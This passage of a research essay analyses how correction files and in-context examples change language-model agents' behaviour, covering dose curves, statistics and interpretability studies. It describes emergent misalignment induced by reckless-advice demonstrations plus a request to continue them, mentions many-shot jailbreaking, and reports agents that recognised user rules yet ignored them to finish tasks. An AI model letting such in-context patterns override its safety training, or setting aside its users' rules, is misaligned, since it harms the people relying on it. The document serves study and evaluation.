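None of these studies varied the number of examples in a context, so they don't show whether correction files produce jumps. But in any dose series, a pass mark can make a gradual change look abrupt, so it's worth using a smooth measure alongside every pass/fail one. If the smooth measure also changes abruptly, the pass mark didn't cause the jump.

### How averaging hides jumps

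Averaging across tasks can make a sudden shift look gradual. In an invented example, an agent does six tasks, and on each one a single entry raises the rate of the target behaviour from 2% to 98%. The tasks differ only in which entry causes the jump, so the average rises more gradually.

| Entries in the file | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
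| Task 2 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Tasks 3 and 4 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Task 5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Task 6 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Average | 2% | 2% | 18% | 34% | 66% | 82% | 98% |

The average rises in a smooth S-curve, although no task ever has a probability between 2% and 98%. The fourth entry would raise two tasks from at most 2% to at least 98% and leave the other four as they were, but someone who saw only the bottom row would expect it to make the agent moderately more reliable on every task. Averaging over sets of entries or over users can mislead in the same way.

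Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern in training. They trained small models of different sizes to add long numbers, using hundreds of random seeds for each size. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped at a certain point, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. Depending on which seeds the researchers picked, they could show either a sudden breakthrough or a nearly straight line. The split remained when they replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure of error, so exact scoring can't have been the whole cause. Their runs differed in their weights, whereas sessions with a correction file share the same weights. The result therefore shows that averages can hide a sudden change, but it isn't evidence that correction files behave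 this way.

Plotting every task and every set separately before averaging can show whether the shift is gradual or happens at a threshold. At four entries, the average in the table is 66%. If every task had a 66% probability of showing the changed behaviour, it would appear in around 13 of 20 sessions per task, mostly between 9 and 17. If each task switches at a threshold, the counts will be close to 0 or 20. The difference is clear even in a small test, and the experimenter can check for it without running extra sessions if the task labels were kept.

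Pooling also makes results look more certain than they are. With four entries in the file, the behaviour would occur in about 80 of the 120 sessions. If all 120 were independent, the 95% interval would be 58% to 74%. But sessions on the same task nearly always give the same result, so the sample is in effect six tasks, four of which show the behaviour. That gives an interval of 30% to 90%, which is the right one to use for a new task.

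### What five or twenty trials can settle

The familiar error bar for a percentage is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n the number of trials. It breaks down in small tests. If the behaviour occurs in 0 of 5 trials, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if five trials had proved that it never happens. For 3 of 5 it gives 17% to 103%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did better at small sizes. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

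(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Trials | Behaviour in none of them | Behaviour in 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 to 43% | 23% to 88% |
| 20 | 0 to 16% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 0 to 4% | 50% to 69% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For 0 of 5 it runs from 0.4% to 46%, so the choice between the two intervals hardly matters here. When the questions fell into related groups, the usual formula failed at small sample sizes even after the standard correction for grouping. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods for such data, which include several sessions on each of a few tasks.

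A post on a personal blog describes an agent that kept writing one Chinese character of a person's name as a similar-looking wrong one. An informal test put three of these errors into the conversation history and, in another condition, added a correction that quoted both the wrong form and the right one. GPT-5.2 wrote the wrong form in 0 of 5 trials with the history alone and in 3 of 5 with the correction added. The post calls this "correction amplification" and concludes that the correction introduced the errors, but five trials per condition are too few to settle that.

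That may be true, but the two intervals, 0 to 43% and 23% to 88%, overlap between 23% and 43%. If the correction made no difference and three errors fell at random among the ten trials, all three would land in the same condition one time in six, and with 15 models tested, there were 15 chances for such a pattern to appear. The result also depends on the scoring rule. In all three trials scored as errors, GPT-5.2 gave the correct name and repeated the wrong character only while explaining the earlier mistake, so scoring the name it actually used would have given 0 of 5 in both conditions.

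The post's reassuring findings are no better supported. It describes 11 models as completely immune because they made no errors in five trials under any condition, but a model that errs 13% of the time gets through five trials without an error about half the time. It also counts three models that the correction helped and two that it harmed, for a total of 16, although only 15 were tested. The post recommends a strongly worded instruction that leaves out the wrong form, since this produced no errors in any model. The test can't show whether the strong wording or the omission helped, or whether either did. The post calls the test exploratory and says that five trials are too few. The test is best treated as an anecdote that suggests an experiment on whether entries that quote the mistake work less well than entries that don't. With 20 trials per condition, 0 errors in one condition and 12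 in the other would have given intervals of 0 to 16% and 39% to 78%, which don't overlap.

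## What experiments with counted examples show

Bigelow and colleagues tested the log-odds formula by varying the number of examples in a prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether it would say various statements. The statements came from five sets of 1,000, each written around one outlook, such as psychopathy, narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. Without examples, the model rarely gives the matching answer, meaning the one a person with that outlook would give. Before each final question, the prompt included between 0 and 128 demonstrations, which were earlier questions with their matching answers. The target behaviour was the matching answer to the final question.

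The experiments covered 25 doses of examples, including every whole number from 0 to 8, with the model's probabilities averaged over 100 random sequences at each dose. The probability of a matching answer followed the S-curve that the formula predicts and levelled off near 100%. Research on many-shot jailbreaking, which uses long runs of examples to get round a model's safety training, had given early evidence that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples.

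The crossover point varied a good deal. Narcissism needed more examples than the other four outlooks, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its examples may provide weaker evidence. Llama-3.1-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, began to match an outlook after only a few examples. A task with swapped labels needed many more. The model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotated these labels so that each had a new meaning. A rule such as "five examples are enough" would therefore fail even within this one study.

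### Moving the crossover from inside the model

The study also used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour without adding any text to the prompt. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. To make the vector for an outlook, Bigelow and colleagues took the average activations after answers that matched the outlook and subtracted the average after answers that didn't. They then added the vector at various strengths while the model answered questions. A negative strength pushes the model away from the outlook.

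In their account, steering at strength m adds a fixed amount, a × m, to the log-odds, whatever examples are in the prompt. The crossover point becomes:

N* = (−(b + a × m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The earlier invented example, with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, crossed at 36 examples. Steering would move that crossing point as follows.

| Amount that steering adds to the log-odds | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +4 |
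|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover point | 64 | 49 | 36 | 25 | 16 | 4 |

With 30 examples in the prompt, raising the steering from 0 to +1 would increase the probability from 37% to 62%. In the experiment, positive steering lowered the number of examples needed and negative steering raised it, as predicted.

A correction file can't steer activations, but if steering works by changing the starting log-odds, a model update that lowered them from −6 to −8 should move the crossover in the same way, raising the number of entries needed from 36 to 64 with no change to the file.

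The match between steering and starting log-odds held only for moderate steering strengths. When Bigelow and colleagues steered more strongly, the answers drifted towards 50%, even with a long run of examples in the prompt. Another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear response to steering. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) took steering vectors from example sentences and used them to shift Llama models' preference between "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". Vectors from the middle and later layers shifted the preference towards the structure in the examples. But with real examples, a surprising sentence shifts a model more than an expected one, and steering didn't reproduce this. A plain count of examples also leaves out how surprising each one is.

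### What the high correlations rest on

For each model and outlook, the formula uses four fitted numbers (a, b, γ and α) to account for 725 average probabilities (29 steering strengths at 25 doses each). To test it, Bigelow and colleagues left out blocks of two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and compared its predictions for the missing blocks with the model's actual probabilities.

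| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 with Llama-3.1-70B and 0.96 for the task with swapped labels. One simple formula can therefore describe the combined effect of examples and steering over a wide range.

These experiments don't show that anyone can forecast a crossover from the first few examples. The formula was fitted to the whole curve, from 0 to 128 examples, at each steering strength that wasn't held out, so it could predict a held-out curve largely by interpolating between its neighbours. It never had to predict the effect of 64 examples from the effect of the first eight. A person with four entries in a correction file who wants to know what twelve would do faces this harder problem. The correlation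 between predicted and true crossovers can also be high when the errors are large. It would be 1 if every predicted crossover were exactly twice the true one.

The results also depend on which behaviours were tested. Bigelow and colleagues picked outlooks that they expected the model to reach within 128 examples, so that the whole S-curve would be visible. Behaviours that stay rare however many examples the prompt contains were therefore unlikely to be included. They also tried traits that the model is more willing to claim from the start, such as an interest in science or music. For these traits, the correlation fell to 0.87, and in some cases the probability rose more sharply or levelled off earlier than the formula predicts. The poorer fit is a concern for correction files, because many entries ask for something the agent already does some of the time.

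The researchers also say that the formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data, and averaging could hide jumps in single sequences. A correction file is a single sequence of entries, so an accurate average over 100 sequences might still be a poor guide to it.

The main results also come from small models choosing between "Yes" and "No". An agent can respond to a task in many ways, and knowing that an entry makes one mistake less likely isn't enough to predict which response will replace it.

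### Sharp changes on coin flips

In an earlier experiment, reported in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023), Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 lists of coin flips that each repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. They asked the model whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced the list, and measured the probability of each answer as each list grew. At first the model gave a high probability to the random process. At some length it switched rapidly to giving a high probability to the non-random algorithm, and it continued to do so as the list grew longer. This happened with all nine patterns, but at different lengths.

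They also asked models to continue the flips. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct went from random-looking continuations to following the pattern with near certainty. An older version, text-davinci-003, changed more smoothly on longer patterns and did not reach the same certainty.

In 2023, Bigelow and colleagues took the sharp changes as a sign that the model selects one explanation at a time. A model that does this acts entirely on the most likely explanation, so its behaviour jumps when a different explanation becomes the most likely. They argued that the change would have been gradual if the model had averaged the explanations, giving each one influence in proportion to its probability.

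A steep curve with a plateau on each side doesn't by itself establish selection, because averaging can also produce one. A flip that fits the pattern has a probability of 1 if the list follows the pattern and one half if the coin is fair. Each fitting flip therefore doubles the odds in favour of the pattern, which adds 0.69 to the log-odds. A perfect averager would go from 10% to 90% confidence in the pattern in about six flips, so the change would have to be clearly faster than that to favour selection.

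The models are also old. By January 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-003, which supplied most of the results, but the researchers obtained similar judgements about randomness from an open model, tulu-2-dpo-70b. Four of the five researchers later worked on the 2026 study of personality questions, which explains sudden-looking changes by a gradual build-up of log-odds instead of selection. The 2023 paper's warning that smooth average curves may hide sudden changes still applies to the 2026 study.

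### When one correction is enough

A steep rise over several examples does not settle whether one example can ever be enough. Zeng and Wang (2026) studied this question in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, using a task whose rules reverse without warning.

The task uses four made-up words, for example "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". For each word, the model has to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5 and a wrong one earns nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct answer for every word switches to the opposite side without notice. A session contains 10 to 16 such blocks of trials, alternating between the two sets of correct answers.

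The table shows how two kinds of learner would respond after a switch. The assignment of words to answers is invented.

| Trial after the switch | Word | Old answer | New answer | Learner that treats each word separately | Learner that infers a general reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baf | left | right | left: wrong | left: wrong |
| 2 | teq | right | left | right: wrong | left: correct |
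| 3 | zir | right | left | right: wrong | left: correct |
| 4 | baf | left | right | right: correct | right: correct |

Both learners get the first trial wrong because they cannot know about the switch. The next trial with a different word is informative because the model has not yet seen that word under the new rules. A correct answer there suggests that it applied the feedback about "baf" to "teq".

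Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by whether they showed such inference. In the model sessions that did, accuracy fell to almost zero on the first trial after a switch and rose to about 80% on the next. Human participants in the same category recovered to over 90%. In the remaining model sessions, accuracy recovered slowly.

Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by accuracy on the same trial that the 80% figure describes. They counted a session as showing inference if its accuracy on that trial, across all its switches, was significantly above 50%. With 9 to 15 switches in a session, passing this test requires a correct answer on at least 77% of these trials, and as many as 90% in shorter sessions. An average of about 80% among the sessions that passed is therefore close to what the sorting guarantees. Sorting would also have created a fast group and a slow group even if the sessions had differed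 only by degree.

Some sessions did pass, which is more informative. Among the open models without extra training, 16.2% of the valid sessions passed. A model that guessed on these trials would pass in 1% to 5% of sessions, so luck is unlikely to account for most of the passes. Larger models passed more often. When Zeng and Wang trained the models further on other sequences from the same task, the share rose to 76.1%. How much a model learns from one example evidently depends on what it has learned before.

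Two details of the method also affect what "a single error" means. For the open models, Zeng and Wang recorded only whether "left" or "right" had the higher probability, so a small shift across the 50% cutoff could look like a complete reversal. And according to their description, the line added to the prompt after each trial gave the correct answer, whatever the model had chosen. The models therefore saw a worked example of the new rule, not just a report that an answer was wrong, which makes the situation more like a correction file than the phrase "a single error" suggests.

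From the third block onwards, each switch also brought back a set of answers that was already in the prompt. One line of feedback then only had to show which of two known rules applied, and in Bayesian terms a single observation can settle that. The same could happen in a correction file. If a model knows both British and American spelling, one entry changing "color" to "colour" might be enough to change "center" and "analyze" too. But a model won't have already learned a convention that exists only in one company, so an entry about it may fix only one case.

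### When the evidence changes direction

The reversal task records only whether answers are right or wrong. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) could observe more of the intermediate behaviour because they used numbers. Llama-3.2-1B has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so they could read the probability it gave each possible next number.

In one experiment, a model read 1,000 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then switched to 700 while the standard deviation stayed the same. The mean of the model's predictions soon settled near 700, but their spread widened after the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to the right value. Someone tracking only the average would have concluded too early that the change was complete. If corrections work in a similar way, an agent's typical behaviour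 could change before its behaviour becomes consistent.

The model adapted much faster than a learner that gave all the numbers equal weight. Sarfati and colleagues calculated what an ideal observer would predict if it assumed that one unchanging bell curve had produced the whole series. By their formula, its predicted mean would be only about 392 after 300 of the new numbers, and 500 after 1,000. The gap shows that this model doesn't simply pool all the evidence in its context. It doesn't show that the model reasons better than an ideal observer, because a Bayesian learner that allowed for sudden switches would also adapt quickly.

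After 300 new numbers, the old ones still outnumbered them by more than three to one, yet the new ones dominated the predictions. This is hard to explain with a formula that contains only the number of examples. If the entries in a correction file disagree, subtracting the number on one side from the number on the other could give a badly wrong forecast.

In a longer test, the mean alternated between 300 and 700 over ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and the model responded faster to later switches than to early ones. As in the reversal task, it changed faster once the alternative had appeared in its context. The researchers call this early evidence. They observed it in one small model predicting numbers, and it is still unclear whether the result applies to ordinary language.

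### Inferring a rule or copying the text

A simpler mechanism than inferring a hidden rule might explain some of the results described so far. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are components of language models that find an earlier appearance of the current token in the context and make whatever followed it more likely. If "test" followed "npm" earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of "test" the next time "npm" appears. The researchers argued that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, as well as in literal copying.

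If the model copies from an entry in a correction file, the entry should have the most effect when the agent's current text resembles it. If the model infers a rule from the entry, the entry could also change the model's behaviour in situations that share no wording with it.

Much of the recent dispute concerns a task that uses 16 unrelated words laid out in a four-by-four grid. Someone starts at one word, repeatedly steps to a random neighbour, and writes down each word. Park and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B such lists without showing it the grid. As the list grew, the model's ability to name a valid neighbour rose sharply, and its activations came to mirror the layout, with neighbouring words closer together. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out the hidden structure and was using it.

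Arditi replied in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that copying alone can explain the result. Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so a model that repeats whatever last followed the current word will always name a valid neighbour, even without having learned the grid. It would also improve as the list grows, because copying works only if the current word has appeared before. When Arditi disabled the attention heads that do this copying, the model's performance fell substantially. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Ransome reproduced Park and colleagues' main result and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

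To separate them, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed two hidden structures in one prompt: the grid and a ring in which each of the 16 words has two neighbours. Each stretch of about 100 tokens came from one structure or the other, in proportions that varied between prompts. They fitted a version of the log-odds formula with a floor and a ceiling to each structure, and found that the model gave lower starting odds to the grid, which takes more information to describe. They also found that the grid's crossover came later as the share of text from the ring increased, and argued that plain copying can't explain this. That seems too strong, because if half the text comes from the ring, a model that only copies would also need about twice as much text to get the same number of steps on the grid.

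Kowalyshyn and colleagues also plotted the model's activations. When the grid and ring used the same words in equal proportions, the plots showed both layouts at once, in separate directions. They argue that copying recent transitions would have blended the two into one. The plots are suggestive, but a numerical measure of the match does not support them. Lower values mean that neighbouring words lie closer together. As the context for the ring grew, the value rose from 0.785 to 0.828, which is the wrong direction, though the change is within the uncertainty of 0.076.

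They then intervened using activation patching. They prepared pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, one from the grid and one from the ring. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its activations for the final word with those from the other prompt, and measured how far its preference moved towards that prompt's structure.

| Layer where they made the replacement | Share of the donor's preference transferred | Score for neighbours whose links were absent from the receiving prompt |
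|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60% | −2.8 |
| 26 | 86% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 99% | 2.0 |

A positive score in the last column means that the model favoured the donor's structure even for links missing from the receiving prompt. This shows that the activations carry information that controls the next word, but not that the model had inferred the whole structure. The donor prompt was 1,400 tokens long and the grid has just 24 links, so the donor prompt almost certainly contained the missing ones. The model could have copied the answer while processing the donor prompt, and patching would then have carried that answer across. A near-total transfer at layer 30 is also unsurprising, because activations so close to the end of the network are almost the prediction itself.

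A steering test avoids part of this problem. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activations for ring prompts from those for grid prompts and added the difference to new ring prompts. At the highest strength, this moved the model's preference 45% of the way to the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same size. The model therefore has a general signal for "grid rather than ring" that affects its output. But adding the signal had much less effect on individual links that were absent from the prompt, where we would expect copying to matter most. They conclude that copying and inference operate side by side, which is reasonable but rests on one model and a very artificial task.

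Other experiments also suggest that copying is only part of the explanation. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models. In-context copying became significantly worse in three of them, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Disabling a different component at the same layer, one that doesn't look back at earlier tokens, did comparable or greater damage. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced how Gemma-2 2B handles five tasks that are more natural. Its lower layers build a representation of each example that is influenced by the examples before it. The model then combines these representations to identify the task. If correction files work in a similar way, the effect of an entry could depend on the entries before it.

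The results on the personality questions are evidence against literal copying. The matching answers were split evenly between "Yes" and "No", so a model that repeated the most common or most recent answer would match only about half the time. The model also could not often copy the answer to a repeated question, because the prompt contained at most 128 of the 1,000 statements. To match nearly 100% of the time, it had to connect the content of a new statement with the outlook behind the earlier answers.

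The reversal task is less clear on this point. After a switch, the line giving the new answer for "baf" may match a line from an earlier block with the same rules, and the lines around that match give the right answers for the other words. A mechanism that looks for longer matches could therefore answer "teq" correctly without inferring a general reversal.

Testing a correction file on two kinds of task can help show how much copying contributes. In the first kind, the session naturally contains wording from the entries, such as the same command or file name. In the second, the same rule applies but the wording is different. If the behaviour appears at a lower dose in the first kind, a forecast based only on those tasks will underestimate the dose needed for the second.

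## Why a written correction is not the same as an example

The experiments in the previous section counted demonstrations, but correction files mostly contain other things. Suppose an agent keeps leaving debug files behind. A user could record the lesson in at least three ways, illustrated below with invented entries.

| Form | Entry | What it offers the model |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A log of an earlier task that ends with the agent deleting its debug files | Behaviour to continue |
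| Document | "On 3 May the agent left two debug files in the project, and the user had to delete them." | A claim to weigh |
| Directive | "Delete debug files before finishing." | An order to carry out |

Each entry counts as one dose, but entries may not all add the same amount to the log-odds. The document is the most ambiguous kind of entry. It suggests that the user dislikes leftover files, but it also describes an agent that leaves them, so a session in which the agent leaves them again would be a plausible continuation. An incident report often combines a document with a directive, so its effect may depend mostly on the one line that states the rule.

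### Orders and examples inside the model

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, looked for this difference inside small Llama models. They presented 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either worked examples or a short instruction, to find out which attention heads mattered for each form. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

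To find out, they recorded each head's average output while the model was doing a task correctly. They then gave the model a prompt with no useful information about the task, replaced one head's output with the recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For each form, they kept the 20 heads with the largest effect. The two lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap, but most of the important heads differ.

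Davidson and colleagues also added up the recorded outputs of the top heads and inserted the total into the model as a steering vector. Inserting both the instruction vector and the example vector usually improved accuracy more than inserting either alone, which fits the common practice of giving an instruction together with examples. However, inserting one vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the benefit came from stronger steering.

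Instruction vectors also worked much better in instruction-tuned models, while example vectors worked in base models too. If this holds for larger models, changing the tuning could make instructions more or less effective without much changing the effect of examples. A crossover point measured with one form would then be an unreliable estimate for the other.

### The same advice as behaviour and as evidence

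Research on emergent misalignment has found a much larger difference between forms. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first saw it after changing models' weights. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* that examples in the context can also cause it. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made the misalignment stronger.

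Earlier prompts of this kind presented the harmful answers as replies for the model to continue, so it was unclear whether the harmful text itself or the invitation to continue it caused the effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented sets of eight pieces of reckless advice, about finance or extreme sports, either as demonstrations or as documents to consult, with the same wording in both cases. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, most of them about other subjects, and had a second model judge whether each answer was misaligned. The table gives the average over ten sets of advice.

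| Subject of the advice | Misaligned answers after demonstrations | Misaligned answers after documents | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 |

The gap was positive for all ten sets on both subjects, and it remained when the researchers kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or law. Human raters who didn't know which condition an answer came from found nearly the same rates. In finance, the gap ranged from 11 to 41 points even though every set contained eight pieces of advice, so the same number of pieces can evidently provide quite different amounts of evidence.

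The effect also depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 had a gap of 10.9 points with financial advice, while Kimi K2.5 had almost none with financial advice but 6.2 points with false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either form, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 answers per condition from each of these models. Zero out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, about the rate Grok showed. A separate test of open Qwen and Mistral models, some given as many as 128 examples, found no consistent advantage for demonstrations, and most of these models refused or became incoherent.

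Further tests with the financial advice help to explain the gap on Gemini. Pairs labelled as negative examples gave a rate of 0% and pairs labelled as case reports gave 0.8%, so the question-and-answer layout wasn't the cause. A log of an assistant's replies gave 3.9%. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents and added a request to continue in the same manner, the rate rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request after safe advice gave 0%, so it had this effect only when there was harmful content to continue.

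In those tests, adding one request changed Gemini's behaviour far more than eight documents had. Surrounding text can also reduce misalignment. When user messages asked Gemini to continue the harmful pattern, 40% to 56% of its answers were misaligned. A system message (text with higher priority than the user's) that marked the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to 0 of 105 answers in each of four comparisons. The software that loads a correction file also surrounds it with text, such as a line asking the agent to follow what comes next. If a software update changes that line, behaviour could change abruptly even though the number of entries stays the same.

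How text reaches the model can also matter. With the request to continue, Gemini followed the harmful pattern about as often when it was in tool output as when it was in the assistant's own earlier replies. Grok followed it in 35.2% of answers after earlier replies containing financial advice, but in only 1.0% after tool output. A file that the agent opens with a tool might therefore affect a model like Grok less than the same file placed in the conversation. Nobody has tested this with ordinary corrections, though, and a model that resists harmful text in tool output may not resist harmless entries.

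The near-zero rate for documents doesn't show how strongly documents affect models in general, because safety training makes models more likely to resist reckless advice. They have no such training against a note about which version of a library a project uses.

### A dose curve that falls

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of items from 2 to 64. The table shows the share of misaligned answers among those coherent enough to score.

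| Items in the context | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, demonstrations | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Finance, documents | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False beliefs, demonstrations | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

The first row shows no slow start. In a related run with no items in the context, none of 256 answers was misaligned, which puts the true rate at 1.5% or less. Two financial demonstrations therefore added at least 3.8 to the log-odds, and the next six added nothing measurable. The sweep didn't test a single demonstration, so it can't show whether the log-odds jumped at the first, jumped at the second, or rose steeply over both.

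The rate then fell, with the log-odds dropping from −0.4 at 2 demonstrations to −2.5 at 64. The formula from earlier sections can't produce this fall. If the first examples make a behaviour more likely, later ones can increase it by less and less, but they can't reduce it. This curve also peaked below 50%, so it has no crossover point, whereas the S-curves that Bigelow and colleagues measured with personality questions levelled off near 100%.

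One possible explanation is that a long run of reckless advice has two opposite effects. Each example adds to the pattern, but it also makes the context look more like something the model should refuse. Liu and colleagues found that refusals became more common in longer contexts. However, they used only one set of examples for the whole sweep, so the decline could come from the particular examples added at higher doses or from the longer prompt. They say they can't attribute it to the number of examples.

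Random variation in the individual answers is a less likely explanation. The first and last rates correspond to about 26 and 5 misaligned answers out of 64, and their 95% intervals (29% to 53% and 3% to 17%) don't overlap. But in the row for false beliefs, most of the differences after the fourth demonstration are small enough to be noise.

Anyone who tested only 0 and 64 financial demonstrations would have found a weak effect and missed the peak. Doses of one and two are therefore worth testing even when the real file is much longer, particularly when looking for unwanted side effects.

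### Showing the mistake beside the correction

In *Corrective In-Context Learning*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) found that wrong/right pairs worked worse than ordinary examples, although they had expected them to work better. They tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. In the ordinary version, the prompt contained eight texts with their correct labels. In the corrective version, each text also came with the label the model had predicted. This prompt ended with a new text and the model's first prediction for it, and the model had to give the correct label.

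The researchers varied how many of the eight predictions in the prompt were mistakes. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores out of 100 on customer reviews.

| Mistaken predictions among the eight | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 93.2 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Predictions shown beside corrections | 93.2 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 55.7 | 8.0 |

Over all tasks and models, the corrective version was significantly worse once two of the eight predictions were mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models, but the models seem to have learned from them to reject their first answer. When all eight predictions in the prompt were wrong, one model scored 8 on a task with two labels, where a confused model would score around 50. The simplest pattern in that prompt was that the correct label is never the predicted one. A model that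 applied this pattern would reverse all its first answers, and since those scored about 91, the reversed ones should score about 9. The same calculation gives 9, 16 and 14 for the other three models on this task, and they actually scored 8, 15 and 12.

The table is also one of the few dose series that use corrections. The score falls slowly at first and then steeply, like an upside-down S-curve. Each score is the average of five runs with different examples. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 with no mistakes in the prompt, 18.9 with six and 0.8 with eight. The scores varied most in the middle of the change, as we would expect if the runs switched at different doses. But the number of correct predictions fell as the number of mistaken ones rose, so both could have contributed to the change.

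A normal correction file differs because it doesn't put the agent's first answer to the new task next to the entries. The risk of the agent changing parts that were right is greater when it drafts something and then reviews the draft against a file that contains only its past mistakes. Including a few cases in which the first attempt was correct and stayed unchanged would make the rule "always change it" fit the entries less well.

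In the same experiments, ordinary examples worked no better when the researchers chose texts that the model had originally got wrong. A past mistake is a good reason to write an entry, but using the text as an example doesn't seem to help more than using any other text.

### From records to rules

Zhou and colleagues tested directives on real coding tasks. They collected two months of one user's sessions with coding agents and picked 19 tasks in which the agent had gone against a request the user had made repeatedly. They removed the request from each task and used 29 checks to test whether six models would meet it anyway.

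| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved from earlier corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Scoped rules, checked during the task | 70.1% |

Showing the model the rules added about 1 to the log-odds of average compliance. Leaving out the irrelevant rules made no real difference, since the gap between 54.0% and 55.0% is about two results out of 174. The rules did better than the retrieved memories, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the search could miss the right memory. All the tasks came from a single user, so the percentages may not carry over to other people's rules.

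The agents' failures suggest why one more entry may not help. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't follow it. Others recognised the rule but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Both already had the rule, so a second copy would add little information. Repetition could still signal that the user cares about the rule, but the diagnostic didn't test that. It compared having rules with not having them, so its results can't be used to estimate γ or a crossover point for directives.

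The 70.1% figure reflects two changes. The rules in that condition included criteria for when they applied and what counted as following them, and a checker then compared the agent's behaviour with those criteria. Checking alone could account for the whole gain, because an agent that complies 54% of the time would reach 79% if it got one independent second attempt after each failure.

Zhou and colleagues' later tests also suggest that checking helps agents follow rules. They gave agents a fixed collection of rules, either as text or through the full system with checks, and measured the share of rounds in which an agent broke at least one preference. On the ClawArena benchmark, the full system reduced this share from 49.8% to 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 84.7% to 68.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On MemoryArena, it reduced the share by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, because agents given the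 rules as text already followed most of them.

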